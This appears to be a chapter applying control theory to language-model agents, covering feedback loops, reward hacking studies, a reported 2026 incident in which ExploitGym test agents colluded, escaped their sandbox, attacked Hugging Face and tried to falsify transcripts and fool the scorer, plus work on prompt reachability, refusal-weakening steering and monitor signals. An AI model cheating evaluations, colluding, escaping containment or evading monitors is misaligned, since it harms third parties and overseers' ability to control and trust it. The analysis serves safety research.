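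Feedback can act on a piece of work or on the way the model goes about it. In output refinement, the model revises the same product in each round. An agent that rewrites an advertisement to get more clicks may make it more misleading every time. In policy refinement, the model changes its course of action, for example by looking for another account to pay from after a payment fails. (The policy π in the loop's equations stays the same in both cases. A different context leads the same π to different actions.)

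In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied how models change strategy. In one task, a model could earn the reward only by editing a checklist to make the user think it had done research that it had not. After each failed attempt, the scaffold showed the model its reward and prompted it to reflect on how to do better, with all earlier attempts still in the context. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the share rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

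More attempts alone would raise the share of runs with at least one success, but not to 2%. No successes in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.03%, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed in 0.3% of runs. The reward and reflections in the context must therefore have changed what GPT-4o-mini did.

The setting was extreme: honest work could never earn the reward, and the scaffold kept prompting the model to try again. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that gaming would be a much smaller part of realistic data. They also saw some models try to finish the research despite being told in the prompt that it was too late. Reflection alone never led to success on the hardest task, which required the model to edit its own reward function.

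They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the successful attempts from several such tasks. In two of three training runs, the model occasionally edited its reward function on its first attempt, with no reflection. It never did so after the standard method, which trained on single attempts. Training can thus make a strategy that began as a response to feedback part of the model's policy.

Those models are old now, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. It could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. In the 2026 tests by Roth and colleagues, the newer models still cheated, at rates that depended heavily on the opportunity. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of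 runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's leaked instructions in 60% of runs and tried to alter them in 5.7%. An explicit ban lowered the rates, but not to zero.

Roth and colleagues also looked for feedback from one game to the next. Three models played 20 runs of ten Wordle games each, with every earlier game in memory. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution. The researchers call hacking "addictive" because once a model had read the solution, it was almost certain to cheat again.

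That word suggests that cheating strengthens a tendency to cheat, but the model may cheat again simply because it has already found the file. Runs could also differ in how likely the model is to cheat, which would make a second offence more common in runs that had a first. An experimenter could move the file after the first offence, or insert a record of cheating into a run that had none. If cheating still rose, the record itself would be acting as positive feedback.

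### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but around 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems by combining software flaws with login credentials they found online.

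In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deception by a model that had itself taken part.

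In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report calls them a by-product of attempts to solve those tasks. The two descriptions are compatible if the loop's effective reference was a pass from the automatic scorer, regardless of what the instructions required.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because the instructions required them to use the specified flaw. Their written reasoning also stated, based on a paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the flag alone would have earned a pass.

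The agents instead looked for ways to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. They tried to substitute easier target programs, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the scorer. They targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked, though OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. METR had an analysis agent label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the motives overlap, but with either motive the agents were trying to pass.

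The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so the agents received no score during a run. They used their own prediction of the scorer's verdict as the reading, and that prediction was wrong. An engineer who had inspected the real scorer to find m(s) would have expected the agents to submit the flag and stop. The effective reference of an agent that plans can therefore depend on a sensor that exists only in the agent's predictions.

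### Feedback or a misaligned policy

The message board affected what agents did. Early on 11 July, one agent posted that it had found a working way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it. Participation then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents active on the board. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

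The board carried negative as well as positive feedback, since messages also held agents back. An agent that had obtained access to an email account asked on the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. After one agent ran a risky experiment and never returned, others posted warnings against repeating it, and the agents became more cautious.

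It is less clear that new participants drew in others. If each had drawn in more, growth should have sped up, at least at first. But 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message, and 76 agents had posted 1,953 within six, so the second three hours brought fewer new agents and fewer messages than the first. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

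The rush to join the attack could likewise have been many agents responding separately to one announcement. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so a message that persuaded one would probably persuade most. If so, joining should have peaked soon after the news. The breakthrough came at about 4:40 a.m., and METR puts the peak hour for joining at 8 to 9 a.m. The delay somewhat favors the explanation that participants recruited others, but it could also be explained by agents reading the board at different times and new successes continuing to arrive.

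A simple explanation that doesn't depend on the message board is that training had produced a misaligned policy, one that cheats when it can't succeed honestly. OpenAI found considerable evidence for this when it reviewed the training runs. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also rose in a run that OpenAI examined. In one such run, unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

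The order of events also favours the policy account of how the incident began. The agent that started the July board was already looking for a way to exploit the repository when it found out that it could leave messages there. Agents usually recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

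Some of the figures fit both accounts equally well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A persistent error would produce that pattern, and so would a policy of cheating when a task can't be solved honestly. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, but a larger budget gives an agent more chances to find it. If each agent has a 2% chance of finding the board in each stretch of work, 18% of agents will have found it after ten stretches and 87% after a hundred, even if nothing builds up from one stretch to the next.

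The two accounts overlap, because the policy responds to contexts that feedback helps to create. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and scaffold of its public product, so a bad policy doesn't produce bad behavior in every context. One could measure what the board added by giving the same model the same tasks without the board, or with neutral messages on it. METR could not run this test on the research model because it could not query the model. On the present evidence, the policy best explains why agents began to cheat, and the board best explains how hundreds of them came to attack the same company.

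These agents did not behave quite like a thermostat or a maximiser of its own score. They gathered credentials and built shared tools long before either could affect a score, and a thermostat doesn't plan ahead like that. But some also ended their own runs to gather information for others. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another decided to obey the collective. A utility function that includes other agents' success would fit these choices, but nobody could have derived it from the task instructions.

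### Blocked agents and integral windup

Impossible tasks raise a further question, which is whether a blocked agent builds up pressure. Control engineers know an effect of this kind. The controller in the heated room never quite reached 20 °C, because it needed some remaining error to keep the heater on. Integral action removes this remainder by adding up past errors. For example, the controller could change its command u after each round by

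u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.25·(20 − y(t))

where y is the room temperature. The command changes until the error is zero. As before, it is 0 °C outside and each unit of heat raises the temperature by 2 °C, so the room needs 10 units. Let the heater deliver at most 16 units, and let each round last long enough for the temperature to settle. Then someone shuts off the fuel for four rounds.

| Round | Room temperature | Command for the next round |
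|---|---|---|
| before | 20 °C | 10 |
| 1 to 4, no fuel | 0 °C | 15, 20, 25, 30 |
| 5 to 9, fuel restored | 32 °C | 27, 24, 21, 18, 15 |
| 10 | 30 °C | 12.5 |
| 11 | 25 °C | 11.25 |
| 12 | 22.5 °C | 10.63 |

As soon as the fuel returns, the room overheats to 32 °C and stays there for five rounds, because the controller has to work off the errors it added up while it couldn't correct them. Engineers call this windup, and they usually prevent it by not adding up errors while the actuator can't respond. With that change, the command would have stayed at 10 and the room would have returned directly to 20 °C.

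A blocked agent accumulates failed attempts in its context, much as an integral controller accumulates error. But windup is more than an analogy here only if longer blocks lead to more extreme actions, and the agent keeps overreacting after the block ends.

Some evidence suggests that agents escalate while they are blocked. On 8 May 2026, in a training run, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned about it at length, then tried and failed to reach the internet through the software repository. OpenAI also found that agents in the July tests often turned to less acceptable methods as they kept working. But an agent that accumulates no error and simply tries permitted options before forbidden ones would behave the same way. The May case also can't show an overshoot,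 because the block never ended.

Agents also don't always escalate when they are blocked, whereas an integral controller would keep raising its command. METR found reasoning in which some of the remaining agents decided to wait after they lost access to Hugging Face and other systems on 13 July. One considered making itself a new access token but waited.

Windup remains an analogy for language-model agents until someone tests it properly. A test could involve disabling a tool for 5, 10 or 20 rounds, restoring it, and counting the unauthorised actions that follow. If windup occurs, these actions should continue even though the permitted route works again, and they should last longer after longer blocks. Removing the failed attempts from the context when the tool is restored should then reduce the unauthorised actions. If the agent goes straight back to the permitted route however long the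 block lasted, it was only searching for alternatives.

It may still be useful to have the scaffold stop the retries when it detects that a required file or tool is unavailable, and let the agent report the task as blocked. In *ImpossibleBench*, a similar option to flag a task for a human reduced cheating by some models.

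## What inputs can make a model do

Instructions, test reports and messages from other agents reach a language model as tokens in its context, so anyone who writes some of those tokens can influence what the model does next. Control theorists measure this influence by determining which outcomes at least one permitted input can produce from each starting point.

### Two rooms and one heater

The reachable set from a starting state x₀ contains every state, or every output, that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce from x₀. A system is controllable if every state is reachable from every starting state.

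Suppose two rooms share one heater. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of degrees by which each room is warmer than the air outside. Every hour, each room loses half of its warmth and the heater adds u degrees to both:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) + u(t)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes u, so the difference between the rooms halves every hour whatever the heater does. If both rooms start at 0, they stay equal, and the reachable set is the line x₁ = x₂. No sequence of settings can then bring one room to 20 and the other to 18, so the system is not controllable.

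With thinner walls, the second room might keep only a quarter of its warmth each hour. From a cold start, a setting of 8 would then bring both rooms to 8, and a setting of 16 in the next hour would bring them to 20 and 18. If the setting u can take any value, including negative ones for cooling, two hours are enough to reach any pair of temperatures.

Kalman's rank condition is the general test for controllability. A linear system with two states and one input has the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and it is controllable exactly when the vectors B and AB lie along different lines. For the identical rooms, B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.5, 0.5) lie along the same line, so the system is not controllable. With the thinner walls, AB becomes (0.5, 0.25), which lies along a different line from B, so the system is controllable.

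Even in the second house, the heater can't keep the rooms at 20 and 18, because holding the first room at 20 takes a setting of 10 and holding the second at 18 takes 13.5.

### When the inputs are strings

Bhargava and colleagues carried these definitions over to language models. Their starting state x₀ is a text that the controller can't change, and the input u is a prompt of at most k tokens placed in front of it. An output y is reachable if some such prompt makes the model produce y straight after x₀. (They exclude the trivial case in which the controller types y itself.)

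Discrete inputs make the reachable set much harder to find. In the two-room house, the effects of inputs add up, so a few trials reveal the effect of every setting. The effects of prompts don't add up, and the Falcon models' vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ prompts of exactly ten tokens, far too many to try. Finding a prompt that works proves that the output is reachable, but the output may still be reachable if a search finds none.

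A model that samples its tokens gives every token at least a tiny probability, so any string might follow any prompt, and the plain definition would count every output as reachable. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this by having the model always pick the most likely token. The alternative is to keep sampling and count an output as reachable only if its probability exceeds some threshold.

### Ten tokens to steer one

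The theorem that Bhargava and colleagues proved for a single self-attention head gives a necessary condition for reachability. For each token of the fixed text, the head's output is the sum of a part that comes from the fixed text and a part that comes from the prompt. To produce a desired output Y*, the prompt's part has to cancel everything in the other part that points away from Y*, and its size has a limit. Y* is therefore unreachable if, for any token i of the fixed text,

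‖Yᵢ⊥‖ > k·γᵢ

Here Yᵢ⊥ is what the head would output for token i without a prompt, minus the component along Y*. The factor γᵢ depends on the head's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of a prompt token's vector. If ‖Yᵢ⊥‖ is 1.5 and γᵢ is 0.2, no prompt of seven tokens can work, because 7 × 0.2 is only 1.4. A prompt of eight tokens passes the test but may still fail for other reasons.

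To test whole models, the researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b produce the token that really came next. In more than 97% of cases, they found a prompt of at most ten tokens that worked. They then took 25 passages and searched for prompts that would produce each of the 75 next tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. Prompts of at most ten tokens worked for more than 85% of these pairs of passage and token overall, though the rate may be lower for some of the 75.

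When they drew target tokens evenly from the whole range of likelihood, the share they reached with Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Among the tokens they reached, unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as likely ones did, and a prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low probability under the ordinary prompt is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce an output.

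These percentages are lower bounds, since a better search might raise them. They also cover only a single output token from models that are now old. The researchers left longer outputs, conversations and tool use to later work.

### Reaching a meaning

A user rarely needs an exact string; "all tests pass" and "no test fails" would do equally well. Soatto and colleagues therefore define a meaning as an equivalence class, a set of sentences that some classifier treats as the same. They call a model controllable if a suitable input makes it almost certain to produce a desired meaning.

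Grouping sentences by meaning makes this demanding standard easier to meet. Suppose a prompt leads to ten phrasings of one message, each with probability 0.099. No single phrasing is close to certain, but together they give the message a probability of 0.99.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings. This depends on their postulate that the model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively one-to-one and covers every meaning. They call this postulate the most fragile element of their analysis and say that testing it would require experiments too large to run. They also define a meaningful sentence as anything that could be assembled from pieces of text on the Internet, which leaves out gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues object to this restriction because it excludes inputs and outputs unlike ordinary text, and an attacker need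 not use ordinary text.

### Measuring control in a conversation

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test of ordinary requests instead of a search for special prompts. It treats a conversation as a control process. The opening text is the starting state, each user message is an input, and each reply is a new state. A readout function turns the reply into a measurement, such as its length in characters. A continuous measurement also needs a tolerance, because a model that writes in tokens may never produce a reply with a formality score of exactly one third. The paper divides such a scale into small bins and counts a value as reached if some reply comes close enough.

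Their guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, which means that an estimate is nearly right with a stated probability. Suppose there are N possible outputs and the experimenter samples m independent conversations from one opening. An output that occurs with probability at least p fails to appear in all m of them with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such output is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and keeping this below δ requires

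m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. For replies of 1 to 10 characters, with p and δ both at 0.05, the bound gives 104 conversations. It holds regardless of how the model works.

Controllability also requires the output to be reachable from other openings. Cheng and colleagues define the α-controllable set as the outputs reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. To estimate it, they sample k openings and keep only the outputs that they reached from all of them. They show that few outputs get in wrongly if

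k ≥ log(ε·δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits the amount of wrongly included output and δ′ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and both others at 0.05, k is 57. All 57 reachable sets must be right at once, so each needs a stricter δ. At δ = 0.001, each opening takes 180 conversations, and the whole test takes 10,260 for an overall confidence of about 90%.

Cheng and colleagues' estimate can leave out outputs that belong in the α-controllable set when α is above zero, although they state that it never does. In their own example, each of four reply lengths is reachable from exactly three of four openings. All four lengths therefore belong to the set for α = 0.25, but sampling all four openings would eliminate every one. An output reachable from 95% of openings has only about a 5% chance of remaining in the estimate after 57 are sampled. High scores on this test are therefore more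 trustworthy than low ones, because a low score may mean only that a few openings failed.

### Simple requests that fail

In the main experiment, three small language models had to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. Another model wrote the openings, and a classifier scored each reply. If the score was off, the next message gave the requested and actual values and stated whether the reply was too formal or too informal. No model covered the whole range within five turns when the first request had no examples, but two of the three did when it had five.

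The table gives coverage with five examples and up to five turns. Coverage is the share of the desired range that lies in the estimated controllable set.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | lower than Gemma | lower than Gemma | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 | 18% | 7% | 61% |
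| An even or an odd number | below 100% | 100% | below 100% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". SmolLM3-3B did poorly on the last task even though it usually gave the right kind of number. This fits the strictness of the estimate, because even one opening from which the model never produces, say, an odd number lowers its coverage.

Feedback often made the replies overshoot. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31% formality, and the first reply scored 99.72%. After the first complaint, the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." It then changed the ending to "immediately", to "without delay" and back to "at once", but the scores stayed near 99.6%. That miss of about three points is within the coverage score's tolerance. When asked for 25.65%, the same model went from 12.27% to 25.24% after one correction.

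Coverage rose steadily with model size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when asked for a given level of formality without examples, even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen openings, requests and readout.

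### Why both findings can hold

A reachable set depends on which inputs the experimenter allows. Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string of up to ten tokens, tailored the prompt to each passage, and found the longer prompts with an algorithm that follows the model's gradients. Cheng and colleagues allowed filled-in templates, such as a request for a story that is 25% formal, and used the same templates for every opening. They confirmed that the formality values they requested were reachable with some input, so when a model failed to cover the range, a different input could have produced the missing outputs.

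Coverage also doesn't measure whether users get what they asked for. When Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for a given colour saturation, two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the entire range from 0 to 100%. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a level barely helped in getting it. To get a chosen output reliably, a user needs a rule for choosing the right input, and neither team set out to find one.

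### One input or every input

An attacker needs only one input that produces a harmful output from one starting point, while an operator trying to prevent that output needs every input to fail from every context the agent might be in. The operator also needs some commands to work in every context. An instruction to stop, for example, is of little use if it works in a fresh context but not after fifty steps. Some models in the stock-trading simulation failed to switch goals when the operator changed the system prompt.

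Both sets of findings are bad for the operator. An attacker can search for short, odd strings that make the model produce very unlikely tokens. The plain requests that operators mostly write often fail to produce the intended output. Testing with sampled inputs doesn't remove the problem, because a PAC bound covers only outputs that are reasonably likely under the tester's choice of inputs.

The attacker's advantage has limits. The strongest search that Bhargava and colleagues used needs access to the model's internals. Other researchers had developed it to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. An operator can also restrict how much text outsiders contribute. In the single-head theorem, a prompt's power to cancel other text grows with the prompt's length, which is some reason to worry about an agent that reads long web pages.

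Soatto and colleagues treat the conflict as a game. The attacker tries to bring the chatbot into a toxic state in as few turns as possible. The designer adds a second input at each turn, such as a reminder in the prompt, to slow the attack while changing harmless replies as little as possible. They don't expect a computable solution for present-day models. They argue that a chatbot needs exposure to toxic text in training, because a detector that has never seen any will separate toxic from harmless text less precisely and give the attacker more opportunity.

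### Steering the activations

An operator who holds the weights has a second input channel, activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. This vector is usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (ICLR 2026) treats that difference as the error in a feedback loop, with layers in place of time steps.

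On this reading, the common steering methods are proportional controllers, which respond only to the present error. They leave a remainder, as the heated room's first controller did. The paper's method, PID Steering, therefore adds an integral term, along with a derivative term for the change since the last layer. With r(k) as the error at layer k, the steering vector is

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + Kd·(r(k) − r(k−1))

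If the errors along one direction are 4, 3 and 2.5, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the third correction is 1.25 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 1.9. The integral term raises the correction because the error has persisted, and the derivative term lowers it slightly because the error is shrinking.

In tests on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, a classifier flagged 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's replies as toxic without steering and 0.51% with PID Steering. For Llama3-8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. The best earlier method reached 0.68% on Gemma and 1.21% on Llama, so PID Steering's improvement over that method on Gemma is within the reported spread between runs. PID Steering also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.1% to 51.3%.

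The stability theorems apply only to the average error over pairs of training prompts. The integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that steering can counteract, and some error may remain. Too much integral gain worsened some results, and the paper's method of choosing gains one at a time may miss better combinations.

The method also may not count as feedback during use. It calculates its error from training-set averages, so the resulting vectors don't respond to how far a new prompt's activations are from the target, just as a heater on a timer doesn't respond to the room's temperature. In the earlier *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a controller that measures how far each input's hidden states lie from the region that training data normally occupy, and pushes them back. To make this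 fast enough, they approximate each layer as a simple linear map, which they admit may not match practice.

Attackers can also use steering. The ICLR paper reports that its method weakened models' refusals of harmful requests more effectively than the alternatives tested. Anyone who can download a model's weights can steer it this way, including people whom the operator would never allow to write a system prompt.

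## Inferring an agent's hidden state with observers

An operator who wants to correct an agent first has to find out its state, some of which is usually hidden. Control engineers have the same problem with any system that has more internal variables than sensors. They ask whether the sensor readings determine the hidden variables and, if so, how to estimate them while the system runs.

### Two rooms and one gauge

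A system is observable if someone who knows its equations can work out its starting state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes observability as the dual of controllability, which concerns how far inputs can move the state.

The two identical rooms that share a heater each lose half their warmth every hour. The heater is off, and a single gauge shows the sum of the two rooms' warmth, y = x₁ + x₂. If the gauge reads 36 now, it will read 18 in an hour and 9 an hour later, whether the rooms started at 20 and 16 or both at 18. No number of readings can distinguish these cases, so the system is not observable. If the second room instead keeps only a quarter of its warmth each hour, rooms at 20 and 16 give readings of 36 and then 14, while two rooms at 18 give 36 and then 13.5. Two readings are now enough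 to calculate the warmth of each room.

The general test resembles Kalman's rank condition. If x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), a system with two state variables and one output is observable exactly when the rows C and CA lie along different lines. Here C = (1, 1). For the identical rooms, CA = (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the same line as C, so the system is not observable. The thinner walls change CA to (0.5, 0.25), which makes the system observable. For larger systems, Nosrati and colleagues require the observability matrix, which stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, to have full rank.

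### The observer equation

Solving for the state in this way works well only if the readings are exact. With noisy readings, engineers often use a Luenberger observer, named after the engineer David Luenberger. It runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects the model at every step:

x̂(t+1) = A·x̂(t) + B·u(t) + L·(y(t) − C·x̂(t))

Here x̂ is the estimate of the hidden state x. The first two terms are the model's prediction. The bracketed term is the difference between the actual output and the output predicted from x̂, and L sets how strongly this difference changes the estimate.

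Subtracting this equation from x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) removes the input. Since y = Cx, the estimation error e = x − x̂ follows

e(t+1) = (A − LC)·e(t)

The error converges to zero from any starting value if every eigenvalue of A − LC has magnitude below 1. If the system is observable, the designer can find an L that achieves this.

Suppose a room's temperature holds steady, so that A = C = 1, and the estimate starts 8 °C too low. If the thermometer makes a random error v(t), the equation becomes e(t+1) = (1 − L)·e(t) − L·v(t). The variance of the estimate's error then settles at L/(2 − L) times the variance of the thermometer's error. With a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the choice of L has these effects:

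| L | Error after 5 rounds if the thermometer is perfect | Lasting error with the noisy thermometer (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 °C | 0.46 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.25 °C | 1.15 °C |
| 1 | 0 °C | 2 °C |

With L = 1, the observer accepts every reading in full, including the thermometer's noise. With L = 0.1, it averages out the noise, but its estimate is still nearly five degrees off after five rounds.

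The Kalman filter avoids a fixed compromise by recalculating the gain L at each step. For one variable with A = C = 1, Bechhoefer's derivation gives L = P/(P + σ²), where P is the variance of the prediction error and σ² is the variance of the sensor error. If the starting error has a standard deviation of 8 °C, the first three gains are 0.94, 0.48 and 0.33. The first estimate depends mostly on the thermometer because the starting prediction is so uncertain, and later estimates depend more on the filter's predictions. If disturbances also keep moving the temperature, the gain levels off above zero, because they keep adding error to the predictions that measurements must correct.

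When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian with known variances, no estimator has a smaller expected squared error than the Kalman filter. Language-model agents meet neither condition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the more general approach of keeping a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, and updating it after each observation.

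### What is hidden in an agent

To apply these ideas to an agent, an engineer has to decide what the state x is. One candidate is the context, which whoever runs the scaffold can record in full because the scaffold assembles it. A customer may see less, so the same agent can be observable to its provider but not to its user. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Google shows the full text in its console but returns only a signed marker to programs that call the model.

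Memory files are also readable in principle, but it is hard to tell which of them will matter, since a note written at step 40 may have no effect until the scaffold loads it at step 400.

Activations are computed from the weights and the context, so a provider can record them too. They are hidden in a different sense, because nobody can directly interpret most of the numbers.

A goal differs from all of these because an observer attributes it to the agent as the best explanation of what the agent does. *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) infers the destination, its size and the intended arrival time from the path of a moving agent that is not a language model. The method treats these as hidden parameters and assumes that the agent follows a law of motion designed to reach the destination on time. No comparable law connects a coding agent's goal to its next command.

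Two goals may also predict the same behaviour on most inputs, so telling them apart requires an input on which their predictions differ. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a coding agent aims to pass tests and a 90% chance that it aims to follow the specification. On a hundred tasks with sound tests, both aims lead to the same repairs, so the probability that it aims to pass tests stays at 10%. Then the operator sets a task with a test that contradicts the specification, as *ImpossibleBench* did. If an agent that aims to pass tests would satisfy this test 80% of the time, and one that aims to follow the specification would satisfy it 5% of the time, seeing the agent satisfy it raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 64%.

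### Different states behind the same text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) believed their paper, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, was the first study of whether language models are observable. They started with a model that picks each token by a fixed rule and receives no outside text. Each new token pushes the oldest one out of the context window. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, its context contains only its visible output. A reader who has the weights can then recompute the activations, so none of the state remains hidden.

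This result fails when the system prompt is hidden. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B were each tested with 100 different hidden prompts, each a single token long. Even after 100 tokens of output, the largest group of prompts that had produced identical text contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and about 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. In another test, the model carried a hidden memory of its previous step, and the user did not know how much the memory held. The largest groups in that test reached about 80% for GPT-2 and about 30% for LLaMA-2-7B.

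A user can tell more hidden prompts apart by choosing a visible prompt that exposes their differences. In an experiment on GPT-2, optimising the visible prompt for this purpose shrank the largest group of indistinguishable hidden prompts to about 1% of the 1,000 tested, or around ten.

One stray token in front of a passage often has little influence, so many of these hidden differences may never matter. But Liu and colleagues also constructed hidden prompts that matched the text of a harmless prompt for a while and then departed from it. An overseer who has seen only the matching part has no evidence about which prompt is present. Liu and colleagues used old, small models, and real system prompts are much longer than one token, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the overseer's inability to tell the prompts apart from matching text doesn't depend on those percentages.

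A later paper, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026), considers a supervisor who sees only text and lacks the resources to check every answer. If a model cites an obscure paper and the supervisor can't check the citation, the supervisor sees the same text whether or not the paper exists, and so gives the same reward. Training on that reward can't teach the model to cite the paper if it exists and abstain if it doesn't. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the two cases look identical, and how often they do is an empirical question.

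Mason and Anand's own measurements suggest that text carries some information. They report AUC, the chance that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across four model families, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36 for accuracy, meaning that the models were usually more confident when wrong. An overseer who treated high confidence as a warning would therefore have scored 0.64 to 0.72 on the same questions, though the reversal might not hold for a different mix of questions. The entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens, reached an AUC of 0.757. But it was misleading for citations, because the models produced invented ones with lower entropy than real ones.

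### Signals for monitoring an agent

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads signals from an agent and flags trouble. Four kinds of signal are in use or under study. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers or acts.

| Signal | What it reveals | When it arrives | What can corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | what the agent does to files, accounts and networks | when the model proposes an action, or after the action has run | harm spread over innocent-looking steps; mistakes that resemble sabotage |
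| Chain of thought | the plans and reasons that the model writes down | usually before the action | missing, misleading or deliberately shaped reasoning |
| Activations | internal patterns that go with, for example, doubt | before each token | a probe that fails on unfamiliar inputs |
| Token probabilities | how strongly the model favours its next words | with each token | confident errors; interfaces that withhold the numbers |

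Token probabilities take little computation to obtain, but they mostly reveal uncertainty. Chen and colleagues linked late changes in these probabilities to wrong answers. At each token, they added the distribution's entropy to the amount the distribution had changed since the previous token. The highest sum in an answer predicted failure on arithmetic problems with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.74 in small models. An overseer knows that maximum only when the answer is complete, although Chen and colleagues also computed it for the first 50 tokens. A model can also assign high probability to a harmful action, in which case this signal may look normal.

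A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, might reveal more than the output does and detect an error before the model writes it. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested whether such probes predict errors better than the model's output does. In some models, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the part of the probe's signal that was independent of the output collapsed. Adding a probe to a confidence monitor in such a model may therefore provide little new information.

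A probe's errors also matter more once the scaffold acts on its output. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) compared ten observers in a small simulated system with a fixed controller. Ranking the observers by estimation error gave nearly the same order as ranking them by control error, with a correlation of 0.95. In a separate test, an intervention improved its target variable but also changed one that should have stayed constant, and a monitor that tracked only the target would have missed the second change.

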